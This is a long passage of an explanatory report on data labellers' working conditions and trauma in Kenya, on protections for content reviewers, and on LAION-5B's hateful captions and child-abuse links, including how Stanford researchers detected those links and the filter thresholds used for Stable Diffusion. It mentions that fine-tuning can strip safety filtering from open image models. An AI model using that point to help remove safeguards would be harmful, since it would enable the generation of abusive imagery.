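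OpenAI said that it had never intended anyone to collect C4 images, that its pre-training filters did not need them, and that it told its own employees to avoid them. When Sama reported trying to collect such material, OpenAI replied that it did not want it. OpenAI said it then did not open the images in question, so it could not confirm whether any were C4. In an earlier statement, however, it had confirmed receiving 1,400 images that included C4, though it may have been repeating the categories in the paperwork.

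Perrigo quotes only a few words of the additional instructions, and the published evidence does not show whether OpenAI asked for examples of every category. If it did, the mistake was OpenAI's. If it instead sent Sama its full list of categories to explain how it sorted images, someone at Sama could have read the list as an order.

Four Sama employees said managers gave another reason for ending the OpenAI contracts, which was a TIME investigation of Sama's work for Facebook. The article, published on February 14, 2022, described moderators watching executions and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days later, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues that the firm would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The dates fit either explanation, and both may have contributed to the decision.

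Sama delivered its last labels in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end. It moved most of the labellers to lower-paid work without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to spare employees such material, the staff answered that the job was how they supported their families.

### Who was responsible for what

OpenAI decided what material to collect and defined the categories, while Sama hired the labellers who had to look at it, paid them and provided therapists. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty, that Sama limited their exposure to explicit content, and that individual counselling was available. In the statement Perrigo quotes, OpenAI does not claim to have checked any of this.

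Sama says its team in East Africa raised the objection to the image pilot after the work had started. Listing the forbidden categories in the contract would have taken little effort and could have prevented the collection. OpenAI's position makes the failure look worse, because if its filters had no use for C4 images, any exposure of Sama's staff to them served no purpose.

### Sama after OpenAI

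In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all content moderation and language work, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook, and concentrate on labelling for computer vision. About 200 people in Nairobi lost their jobs. Other labelling work can also expose workers to disturbing or intimate material. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, reports emerged in February 2026 that Sama's workers were reviewing footage from Meta's smart glasses. Workers said they had seen nudity, sex and people using the bathroom, and that some of the people filmed did not know they were being recorded.

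Meta paused the work and then ended its contract with Sama. In April, Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reported that Sama planned to continue labelling data and evaluating models. In November, TIME (2026) reported that Sama, which had faced repeated lawsuits, was liquidating.

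A contractor can also lose a client for reasons unrelated to its workers. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI began phasing out the labelling firm Scale AI in June 2025, days after Meta invested billions of dollars in Scale and hired its founder. OpenAI said it had already been reducing its use of the firm.

### Pay and contracts in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI told the news agency AFP (2025) that it has strict rules for subcontractors on safety, fair pay and workers' rights, and acts when subcontractors break them. These promises are broader than the ones it described to Perrigo, but outsiders can't test them without knowing who the subcontractors are and what they pay. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told AFP that most labellers still work as freelancers or on short contracts, without employee protections.

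WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers. In the month before the survey, women had earned an average of about 21,850 shillings from their main employer or platform, and men about 26,100 shillings (roughly $200). More than four years earlier, Sama's junior labellers had a basic salary of 21,000 shillings before bonuses. The comparison is rough because the survey covers many kinds of data work and the averages don't account for hours worked. The sample is also small, and the respondents volunteered during the layoffs at Sama.

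Most respondents earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs. But only two in ten men and none of the women earned the Living Tariff, WageIndicator's estimate of what self-employed workers need after paying for things like insurance, electricity and internet access. Women also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work in the month. CloudFactory, another outsourcing firm, has started offering three- and six-month contracts on new projects, which the organisers count as progress.

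AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) describes moderators whom a US outsourcing firm put "on the bench", meaning that they were nominally employed and on call but could go months without pay. Others said that software scored their speed and accuracy, and that the scores affected bonuses and contract renewals. A moderator from Tigray, in Ethiopia, said that ambiguous posts about the war there had lowered these scores, and therefore bonuses.

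These people reviewed social media posts, but similar incentives could make the labels for a training-data filter less accurate. A labeller who loses money by pausing over a difficult passage has a reason to guess rather than ask, and the classifier then learns from the guess. Sama's commission for speed and accuracy on the OpenAI project could have had this effect, though Perrigo reports no evidence on the quality of the labels.

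### The Data Labelers Association

Content moderators in Kenya formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023, after problems at Sama that Mathenge documents on film in *Data Workers Organizing*. Former labellers from the OpenAI project also petitioned Kenya's Parliament for stronger protections, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 450*.

At the end of 2023, ten data workers formed a group. They wanted to set up a trade union but found it difficult, so in early 2025 they founded the Data Labelers Association instead. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* reported that 339 people joined in the first week. Membership had reached 1,100 by June 2026, a small share of the workforce, since the association says it met and trained about 30,000 workers in six months. One of the founders said in WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for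 invisible workers* that most members keep their membership secret because they fear reprisals from the platforms.

*'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the association wants an end to restrictive non-disclosure agreements and a code of conduct that includes an employment contract, fair pay, breaks and psychological support for people who see harmful material. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame for a data labelling company. The association's president, Joan Kinyua, says that labellers often do not know which company they are working for or what it is building. These labellers cannot do what the woman at Sama did and ask the client about a doubtful passage.

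Larger human rights organisations have paid less attention to these demands. Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026), a briefing on generative AI, names data annotators as part of the supply chain, but its chapters cover topics such as web scraping, privacy and discrimination, not annotators' pay. Amnesty calls for a ban on generative systems that rely on unlawful scraping, but developers who switched to licensed data would still need people to label it.

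Kinyua (2026), in *Human Capital*, argues that publicly naming the client companies works better than the law, because they dislike bad publicity. Publicity does get their attention, but it can also harm the workers. Sama's staff lost work because of TIME's 2022 article, if their managers' explanation was right, and more than a thousand lost their jobs after the reports about Meta's glasses. Publicity may do more good when campaigners ask a client to improve a contract than when the client's easiest response is to end it.

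Kinyua also says that under a 2024 Kenyan law, workers can sue only the outsourcing firm, not the technology company that hired it. If that is correct, anyone whose claim over work at Sama is covered by the law would have to sue a firm that is liquidating.

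## What reviewing graphic material does to people, and what reduces the harm

All four Sama workers whom Perrigo interviewed said that labelling text for OpenAI had scarred them, but four accounts are too few to show how common such harm is. Larger groups of workers have reported harm from social media moderation, which involves looking at posts that users or software have flagged and deciding whether to remove them. Most of the evidence on this kind of work concerns moderators rather than people who label training data.

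### Evidence from social media moderators

*Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2024) surveyed moderators about their work and health. Those who saw distressing content more often reported more psychological distress and more secondary trauma (trauma symptoms in someone who has witnessed other people's suffering). The link was weaker among moderators with supportive colleagues. These results are consistent with the material causing harm, but a single survey can't establish that, since people who are already distressed may find more of the material distressing.

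As part of a lawsuit in Nairobi, Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed former Facebook moderators who had worked for Sama between 2019 and 2023. Of the 185 people in the claim, 144 volunteered to be assessed, according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024). Kanyanya classed 81% of those he assessed as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition in which people relive terrible events in nightmares and flashbacks and avoid reminders of them. One woman developed a fear of dotted patterns after seeing maggots crawl out of a decomposing hand.

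The moderators still had symptoms when Kanyanya examined them about a year after they had stopped the work, and many cried during the sessions, according to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. Odongo (2026) adds in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* that at least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills. Kanyanya concluded that moderating Facebook was the main cause of their conditions.

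The claimants who volunteered may have been sicker than the 41 who stayed away, but that alone can't explain the 81%. If Kanyanya's diagnoses are right, the rate of severe PTSD among all 185 claimants would still be about 63% even if none of those 41 had it. A bigger problem is that the claimants are a selected group, each seeking 50 million shillings (about $390,000) for mental distress, and their lawyers filed the reports. They had also lost their jobs, and some had moved to Kenya from other countries and say they had to share dormitories with strangers, all of which can also harm a person's health.

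Sama also employed people in Nairobi to label harmless pictures. Assessing some who had lost their jobs at about the same time, as a comparison group, would have helped to estimate how much of the moderators' distress came from the dismissals. The assessments are good evidence that many of these moderators were seriously ill, but weaker evidence about how much of the illness the videos caused, and they can't be used to estimate how common such illness is among moderators in general.

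### The Kenyan lawsuits

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022, and the larger group followed in 2023. Their allegations include forced labour, human trafficking, unlawful dismissal and harm to mental health. Meta, Sama and Majorel, the firm that took over the moderation work, deny the claims. Meta also argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it is not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators.

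So far the courts have mostly decided who can be sued, and none of the rulings described here establishes that the work made anyone ill. In 2023 a judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software, according to Conflict of Laws, a legal blog. The court also said that Facebook should provide medical and psychological care during the case. Settlement talks collapsed that October, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal upheld the decision that Meta could face trial, MyJoyOnline reported.

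In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director and several people who had given statements for Sama to appear for cross-examination. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that the moderators dispute the director's statement that Meta's system had no surveillance features. The dispute matters for the health claims as well as the employment claims, because Odongo describes medical reports in which moderators say the company tracked their activity to the minute. The court had not yet set a hearing date.

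Sama's liquidation may leave it unable to pay damages, but the moderators have asked the court to make each defendant liable for the full amount. If it agrees, they could collect the money from Meta. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation.

### How far the evidence applies to people who label training data

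A separate lawsuit, which 30 former Sama workers brought against Sama and Meta, directly concerns labelling for AI (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One of them says his job was to classify and annotate images and video, that everything on his screen on his first day was sexual, and that some of the material showed children aged 13 to 18. He also says a project for Meta's smart glasses exposed workers to scenes of bombings, gunfights and strangling. These are allegations, and Muthoni mentions no medical assessments like Kanyanya's.

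The material labellers review can clearly be as bad as anything a moderator sees, but the pace may be quite different. Facebook's moderators in Nairobi first had 70 seconds for each item and later 50, according to Odongo. Over eight hours without a pause, that comes to between 411 and 576 items. The people who labelled text for OpenAI handled at most 250 passages in a shift by their own count, which was much higher than Sama's. They also did the work for only a few months, while some moderators did theirs for years.

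Format probably matters too. A written description of torture is less vivid than a video with sound, though the OpenAI labellers' accounts show that text can also be distressing. Some moderators also reviewed footage of wars in their own region, where they might have recognised a victim. Someone labelling old pictures from the web is less likely to recognise a victim, or to feel that they must decide quickly to stop a crime in progress.

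A developer building a classifier also has far more control over volume than a social network, which has to deal with whatever its users post. The developer can decide how many examples people must look at. But it tends to pick examples that are likely to be harmful, so a labeller may see fewer items and a larger share of terrible ones.

The 81% figure therefore can't be applied to labellers, but they are still at risk, and the risk probably grows with exposure. A developer planning a labelling project has good reason to assume that some of the labellers could become ill.

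### Contractors who compare Copilot's image edits

Some people see disturbing material in their work for an AI company without having taken a job reviewing it. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on contractors who judge pictures edited by Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos* (2026) summarises the documents and interviews behind the story.

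A contractor sees a user's request, the original photo and two versions edited by Copilot, then chooses the better one. The instructions cover whether Copilot made the requested change, whether it left the rest of the picture alone, whether there are visible defects, and how good the image is overall. If the user asked for a cup on a table, only the cup should be new. Contractors are told to trust their first impression when in doubt.

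Contractors described prompts to enlarge women's breasts, shorten their skirts or put them in sexual positions. They also came across upskirt photos, pro-anorexia material and fetish images of children's cartoon characters. One said that faces were always uncensored and that many of the requests were "dubiously consensual". At least hundreds of people have done this work, but the documents don't show what share of their assignments was sexual.

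The contractors rated how well Copilot had carried out a request, not whether it should have. One complained on an internal message board of having to judge which model had produced the appropriate bust size. Another opened a set of eight upskirt photos and asked for a warning on unsafe content. These contractors sometimes opened an assignment with no idea what was in it, whereas people who apply to be moderators have at least some chance of knowing what the job involves.

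Microsoft responded that it uses customer data as its terms of use describe, including to make improvements. It also states in its privacy FAQ that it saves Copilot conversations by default. Accepting the terms may count as consent from the user who uploads a photo, but a woman in that photo hasn't agreed to anything and may not know that the edited version exists. Prolific, which hired some of the contractors, did not comment to 404 Media. It acknowledges in its guidelines that generative AI can expose workers to content that researchers did not expect.

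Much of this exposure looks avoidable. Microsoft could first run a classifier over the requests and photos and keep the sexual ones out of the ordinary comparison work. It would lose some information about how Copilot handles those requests, but if Copilot ought to refuse them, Microsoft has little need for people to judge which edit is more convincing.

### Measures that protect reviewers

Showing images in greyscale makes blood and wounds less vivid, and many review decisions don't depend on colour. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan (2019) tested greyscale and blurring with professional reviewers doing their normal work. They measured review quality, time per review, and the reviewers' mood before and after the change, using a standard questionnaire on positive and negative feelings. Greyscale significantly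 reduced the emotional impact and was simple to introduce. Reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with.

Fully blurring an image can hide what a reviewer is looking for. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tested six designs with workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some designs let workers start with a blurred image and reveal more only when needed. This interactive blurring reduced the emotional impact without making the workers slower or less accurate. Control over the blur may explain why the two experiments had different results, though they also used different people and material.

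Both experiments measured how people felt around the time of the work, so neither can establish that greyscale or blurring prevents PTSD. Meta told Stockwell that its moderators can set their review tool to blur graphic content or show it in black and white, but a large group of its former moderators in Nairobi became ill. It is unclear which moderators had these settings between 2019 and 2023 or used them, and a moderator with 50 seconds for each item has a good reason to leave the blur off. The illnesses therefore don't prove that the settings are useless.

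Neither blurring nor greyscale would help the Copilot contractors much, because blurring hides the defects they have to find and greyscale hides changes in colour.

**Smaller images.** Shrinking a picture removes detail much as blurring does, while leaving the layout visible. It should work well for labellers who only have to separate obvious pornography from landscapes, but badly for those looking for a small wound or a weapon in the background. Neither of the experiments on blurring tested shrinking, so its effect on distress, accuracy and speed can only be inferred.

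The evidence that shorter hours reduce harm is indirect and comes mainly from Spence and colleagues, who found that distress rises with exposure. The Nairobi moderators told Kanyanya that they reviewed graphic content for eight hours in a row, and sometimes ten. A document in the newer lawsuit sets out a seven-hour schedule with a 46-minute break and 28 minutes for wellbeing. Working time later rose to eight hours and 26 minutes, and the break fell to 30 minutes.

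If the amount of material stays the same, an employer that shortens reviewers' hours has to expose more people to it. If harm is proportional to the time spent, halving everyone's hours and doubling the staff would halve the harm to each person but leave the total unchanged. The total falls only if the later hours do more damage than the early ones. That is plausible for people who get no time to recover, but it has not yet been measured in these workers.

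**Rotating people** between graphic and ordinary material has the same limitation, but it breaks up the exposure without cutting anyone's pay. It requires other work for them to do. The labeller who says he saw only sexual content on his first day describes a day without rotation. Rotation could also slightly reduce accuracy, since people who have just switched tasks may be less familiar with the rules, but the Kenyan records and the experiments on image display contain no figure for this.

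**Counselling.** Sama says it offered unlimited mental health support, according to the Associated Press (2026), but the moderators say they had too little access to counsellors. Because the two sides disagree about what the moderators received, the Nairobi cases provide little evidence about whether good counselling works. According to Odongo, many moderators signed confidentiality agreements that kept them from telling a therapist what was causing their symptoms. An employer could remove this obstacle at almost no cost by exempting conversations with health professionals.

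Counselling also has to continue after the contract ends. If Kanyanya's patients were still ill a year after leaving, some of them would have needed a therapist when only current staff could see one. Their medical cover was reportedly about 50,000 shillings (roughly $390) each, which would not pay for much psychiatric care.

**Sending people only the uncertain cases.** Suppose a classifier sorts 100,000 images, of which 1,000 are violent. It clears 95,000, flags 800 with high confidence and marks 4,200 as uncertain. The table gives a plausible distribution.

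| Classifier's verdict | Images | Violent | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that the image is harmless | 95,000 | 20 | 94,980 |
| Unsure | 4,200 | 280 | 3,920 |
| Confident that the image is violent | 800 | 700 | 100 |

If reviewers check everything that isn't cleared, they see 980 violent images. If the developer deletes the 800 images confidently classified as violent without review, they see 280 violent images, a reduction of 71%. The total number of images they review falls by only 16%, so the measure reduces their exposure to violence much more than it reduces labor costs. It also deletes 100 harmless images by mistake. This matters little for training data, because nobody is waiting for a picture to be restored, but the earlier loss of pictures of women from OpenAI's data shows why the developer should check which harmless images are deleted.

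This looks like the best of the measures for labelling projects, since it removes exposure instead of softening it. It also suits active learning, which needs labels for the same uncertain images. But the estimate depends on invented figures, and review could be slower, because difficult images take longer to judge than obvious ones.

### Whether AI can replace reviewers

There is a strong case for replacing most reviewers with software, which graphic material can't harm. Software can already match known files, delete obvious pornography and sort the rest by likely harm. It can also supply many of the labels that people used to provide, as it did for the classifier that checked DALL·E 3's pictures. People still checked a sample of images for that classifier, which would take one person about 14 hours at 50 seconds an image. A company that still has hundreds of people label clear-cut violence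 by hand needs a good reason for doing so.

Meta is moving towards using more AI in moderation. In *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (Burne, 2026), a former trainer at the company says human reviewers remain essential. The argument for human reviewers is narrower for a training-data filter, because a mistake rarely puts anyone in immediate danger, but three kinds of judgement are still hard to hand over to AI.

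People have to define categories such as graphic violence. Whether a photograph of a massacre counts as graphic violence or as history depends on what the developer wants the model to learn, so a more accurate classifier can't settle it. People also have to check the classifier against something other than its own output. If one AI model writes the labels and a similar model grades the result, both may miss the same kind of image, which would make the measured recall too high. Finally, people are needed for material that is new or depends on local knowledge, such as a slogan from a recent war in a language with little training data. Software can flag such an item for a person only if it detects something unusual.

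The Copilot work is different because Microsoft wants to know which picture people prefer. An AI model can predict their preferences, but the company would still need some human answers to check the predictions, though not for upskirt photos.

Automation can also make the remaining jobs worse. If a company cuts its reviewers from 100 to 10 and sends them only what the software can't decide, the total exposure may fall by half while each remaining person sees five times as much. They would also lose the harmless pictures that used to fill part of their day. The savings from automation should therefore pay for shorter shifts and longer care for the people who stay. The company also has to count what each person sees, because the team's total can fall while each reviewer's exposure rises.

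## LAION-5B and the Stable Diffusion models trained on it

LAION-5B is a public list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, published it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. OpenAI had filtered the training data for DALL·E 2 and kept it private, whereas LAION left most of the offensive material in its list, attached a score for how unsafe each image seemed, and let users decide what to remove. Because the list was public, outsiders could check what was in it.

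### How LAION assembled the list

Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded LAION in 2021 to create open datasets and models, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). *LAION Roars*, an article about the project, reports that volunteers put LAION-5B together for roughly $10,000.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built the dataset. They searched Common Crawl for images with alt text, a short description that websites provide for people who can't see a picture. About 300 small cloud computers downloaded the images. Software discarded tiny files and very short captions, and then CLIP, the model OpenAI had used for its own filters, scored how well each image matched its caption. LAION dropped English pairs scoring below 0.28 and other pairs scoring below 0.26, which cut about 50 billion images to just under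 6 billion. The CLIP step only tests whether the caption fits, so a violent photograph with an accurate caption would pass.

The published list contained no images. Each entry had a link, a caption, the image's dimensions and several scores. One score, p_unsafe, came from a classifier for sexual content and ran from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). The classifier flagged about 3% of the images, or roughly 175 million. LAION tried to remove illegal images but kept offensive ones, partly so that researchers could study them.

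Anyone who wanted a filtered dataset had to choose a score threshold and apply it before training. This allows a team building a pornography detector to keep images that a team making picture books would remove, but it only works if every user chooses sensibly. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the dataset for academic research only and warned users not to rely on the scores to produce a truly safe subset. They could not enforce this once people had the list. Stability AI, which had helped fund LAION-5B, trained Stable Diffusion models on parts of it and released them to the public.

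### Hateful captions and pornography

Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe had already examined LAION-400M, an earlier list of 414 million images, in *Multimodal datasets* (2021). They searched it with LAION's tool and found pornography and degrading stereotypes. Such searches show that the material is there but not how common it is. Google's developers also found pornography and racist slurs in LAION-400M, which they had used to train the first version of their image generator Imagen. Google never released that version. LAION responded to the early audits by improving the labels for its next dataset, LAION-5B.

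Two years later, *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) measured how the share of hateful captions changed as the dataset grew, by comparing LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, with 2.32 billion entries. The researchers ran 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets through a program that detects misogyny and racism. The program scores each caption separately for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech, and the researchers counted a caption if any score exceeded 0.5.

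An earlier version of the study, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* by Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), also tested two models of the same type as CLIP, one trained on each dataset. Each model classified portraits of 597 people by picking the best fit from eight labels: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person.

| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
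|---|---|---|
| Captions checked | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| Captions flagged | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| Faces labelled "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Black women labelled "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Black men labelled "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |

Birhane and colleagues describe the rise in flagged captions as nearly 12%. This figure is cautious because it compares the lowest plausible rate for the larger dataset with the highest plausible rate for the smaller one. The central estimates differ by about 15%. The absolute rise is small, at 46 more captions in every 100,000, but the larger dataset would still contain about 8 million flagged captions.

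Something other than size may explain why the larger dataset had a higher share of hateful captions. LAION required a match score of 0.3 for the smaller dataset but only 0.28 for the larger one. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation, and say LAION may have drawn on worse parts of the web as it expanded. The detector also makes mistakes, which matter a lot when it flags only three captions in a thousand, so the comparison between the datasets is more reliable than either percentage alone.

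The changes in the face test are much larger, but they come from a single pair of models, and other differences in training could have contributed. Even so, a model that labels 77% of Black men's portraits "criminal" has learned something harmful. Such bias also matters for image generators, because Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP-type model to interpret prompts.

The audit does not show whether the share of pornographic images also rose, because LAION-400M had only three labels for unsafe images, while the larger dataset had scores.

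The researchers found that filtering by image leaves hateful text behind. LAION recommended removing images with a p_unsafe score of 0.5 or more. About 6% of those images' captions were likely to be hateful, compared with 0.24% of the captions for the remaining images. But these figures imply that more than half of the hateful captions belong to images the classifier passes, because it flags so few. Some captions describing sexual violence against women accompanied inoffensive pictures. A developer would have to filter the captions separately to catch these.

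LAION had reported that its image classifier was right about 96.1% of 3,000 test images. Birhane and colleagues reasonably criticised the use of accuracy as the only measure. In a collection where 3% of the images are unsafe, a program that calls everything safe is right 97% of the time. They wanted LAION to publish scores from several detectors, for both images and text, and to report what each threshold removes.

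### The Stanford search for child abuse images

People had suspected for some time that LAION's lists included links to CSAM. In 2021 LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in a public chat that the group had tried to remove such links but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), the AI researcher Alex Champandard later found an entry whose Spanish caption seemed to describe child exploitation. His tip led David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, to investigate.

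For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) had to search for images that US law didn't allow the researchers to look at. Thiel explained the method to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches the image behind a link and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. By default it accepted about five links a second, so checking every link in LAION-5B would have taken 37 years. Thiel therefore started with the images most likely to be abusive, judging by LAION's unsafe scores and words in the captions.

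Thiel sent the matching links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff can legally view such images. The staff confirmed the real cases and rejected false matches. Each confirmed image then became the starting point for a nearest-neighbour search, like the one OpenAI had used for DALL·E 2's filter.

MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the first pass over one part of the dataset found 27 matches. A search for their neighbours produced 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of these, representing 43 different images, some of which appeared as many as eight times. About one in 22 of the neighbours still online was therefore a known abuse image, a far higher rate than in the dataset as a whole.

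Thiel used a classifier from Thorn to look for uncatalogued abuse images and sent its highest-scoring results to C3P. The team also compared the exact fingerprints in LAION's files with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The researchers did not view any abuse images, and they reported the matches to NCMEC, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

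The search found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The other 2,218 may also have been abuse images. The true number in the dataset was probably higher, because about 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead and the lists of known images are incomplete. Thiel guessed that it was two to five times the number found.

Most of the abuse images had an unsafe score above 0.9. This may be partly because Thiel looked first at images with high scores. But a developer who had removed everything above LAION's recommended threshold would have avoided most of the images Thiel found. Thiel also argued that LAION could have caught all the known images by working with a child protection organisation from the start. LAION had instead searched for concepts such as "underaged", a legal category that an image model doesn't identify reliably.

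The 1,008 confirmed images are about one in 5.8 million of the images in LAION-5B, and their effect on Stable Diffusion is uncertain. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, especially where the same victim appeared repeatedly. But the study does not show that they had a large effect beyond the problem Thorn described, in which a model combines adult pornography with ordinary pictures of children.

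### The cleaned dataset and what it could not repair

LAION withdrew its datasets on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known about the links for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have let LAION remove the links sooner.

In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION (2024) explains that C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation supplied about 16 million fingerprints of known abuse images and links, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION compared these with fingerprints of its own images, which it had computed in 2023 to guard against attackers who might replace the picture behind a link, so it could find matches without opening any of the links.

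LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. The counts for the three sources add up to 2,861, presumably because some images were on more than one list. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to abuse images known to its partners, since many of the links were probably dead. However, LAION matched exact fingerprints, not perceptual ones, and could check only for catalogued images, so the original dataset could well have contained more abuse images.

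If LAION had removed only the illegal links from its corrected list, anyone could have found child abuse images by comparing that list with the old one. Thiel had worried about this and thought that LAION would have to make much larger changes. LAION removed millions of other entries as well. Its "research" version leaves out about 65 million images that had both a very high unsafe score and a suspicious caption. The 2,236 known links are about one in 29,000 of those removals. A stricter version, "research-safe", leaves out about 176 million images.

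LAION also deleted 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children. It still didn't claim its filters could find everything. A LAION member wrote that finding everything was impossible "short of hiring people to review each image" in *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a discussion that the user mattmdjaga started on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. At ten seconds an image, nearly 9,000 people would need a year to review LAION-5B.

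The new list didn't change copies of the old one that people had already downloaded. LAION urged them to compare their copies with the new list and delete everything missing from it, but couldn't make them. Someone who had also downloaded the images could still have an abuse image on a hard drive long after the original link had gone dead.

The new list also did not change any model trained on the old one. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models, and recommended that people stop distributing those based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had safeguards. Thousands of such models probably existed by then. Thiel knew of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make explicit images of schoolchildren.

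### The filters for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI started filtering LAION-5B more strictly in 2022, a year before the Stanford study. The first widely used versions of Stable Diffusion had been trained on both sexual images and pictures of children. Stability AI told 404 Media that it had trained its own models on a filtered part of the dataset, and that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5.

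For version 2.0, released in November 2022, developers removed images with an unsafe score above 0.1, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, explained the decision in a chat message: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." NSFW ("not safe for work") here mainly means nudity and pornography. He said the developers had to remove one or the other. Removing NSFW images was a sensible response to the problem of combining concepts, and it didn't require anyone to identify every illegal image.

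A threshold of 0.1 was much stricter than the 0.5 that LAION recommended. If the score is treated as a probability, the filter removed even images with an estimated 85% chance of being safe. A filter this strict probably removes many harmless pictures of people, as OpenAI's filter did. The model card says that faces and people may not be generated properly, but it doesn't say whether the filter contributed to this.

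The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that some users accused Stability AI of censorship and argued that an artist's brush doesn't restrict what the artist can paint. Others complained that they could no longer imitate Greg Rutkowski, a popular fantasy artist, by adding "in the style of" and his name to a prompt. Fortune (2022) reported that images of celebrities had also become harder to generate.

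Mostaque said that the filter had not caused the loss of artists' styles. Version 2.0 also replaced OpenAI's CLIP, which interpreted the prompts, with a similar model trained on LAION's data. The new model recognized fewer artists and celebrities. Since both changes arrived in the same release, users couldn't easily tell which had caused a given problem.

The developers relaxed the filter for version 2.1. *stable diffusion v1 vs v2*, a comparison of the models, reports that they started from version 2.0 and trained it for another 55,000 steps (each an adjustment of the model's weights) with the old threshold, then 155,000 with a threshold of 0.98. The table shows how differently LAION and Stability AI used the same score.

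| Dataset or model | Removes images with a score above |
|---|---|
| LAION's advice for LAION-5B | 0.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, first 55,000 extra steps | 0.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, last 155,000 steps | 0.98 |
| Re-LAION-5B research | 0.95, if the caption is also suspicious |
| Re-LAION-5B research-safe | 0.45 |

According to the comparison, the developers had basically turned off the filter for the last steps. This is nearly right, since a threshold of 0.98 removes only images the classifier is almost certain are unsafe. But that threshold would have removed most of the known abuse images, because LAION later found that the great majority of its matches scored above 0.99. The looser filter was therefore a reasonable defence against known abuse images, but a poor one against a model learning about nudity and children separately.

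Users could also undo the filtering. Mostaque told critics that they could fine-tune the model on nude images, and that adding something to a model was much easier than removing it. Nichol had given the same reason for OpenAI's strict filter, but OpenAI controlled access to DALL·E 2, while anyone could retrain Stable Diffusion. According to Microsoft Azure, the fine-tuning method DreamBooth can teach a model a particular subject from five to ten pictures. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Friedrich and colleagues later measured how much fine-tuning reduces an image generator's safety.

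Many people could keep using version 1.5 instead of retraining 2.0. According to Thiel, 1.5 was still the most popular model for generating explicit images in late 2023. Hobbyists had fine-tuned it to make better explicit images and shared the results on sites such as Civitai. Once a company has released an open-weight model, filtering the next version's training data better affects only the people who switch to that version.

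### Open datasets and models since the repair

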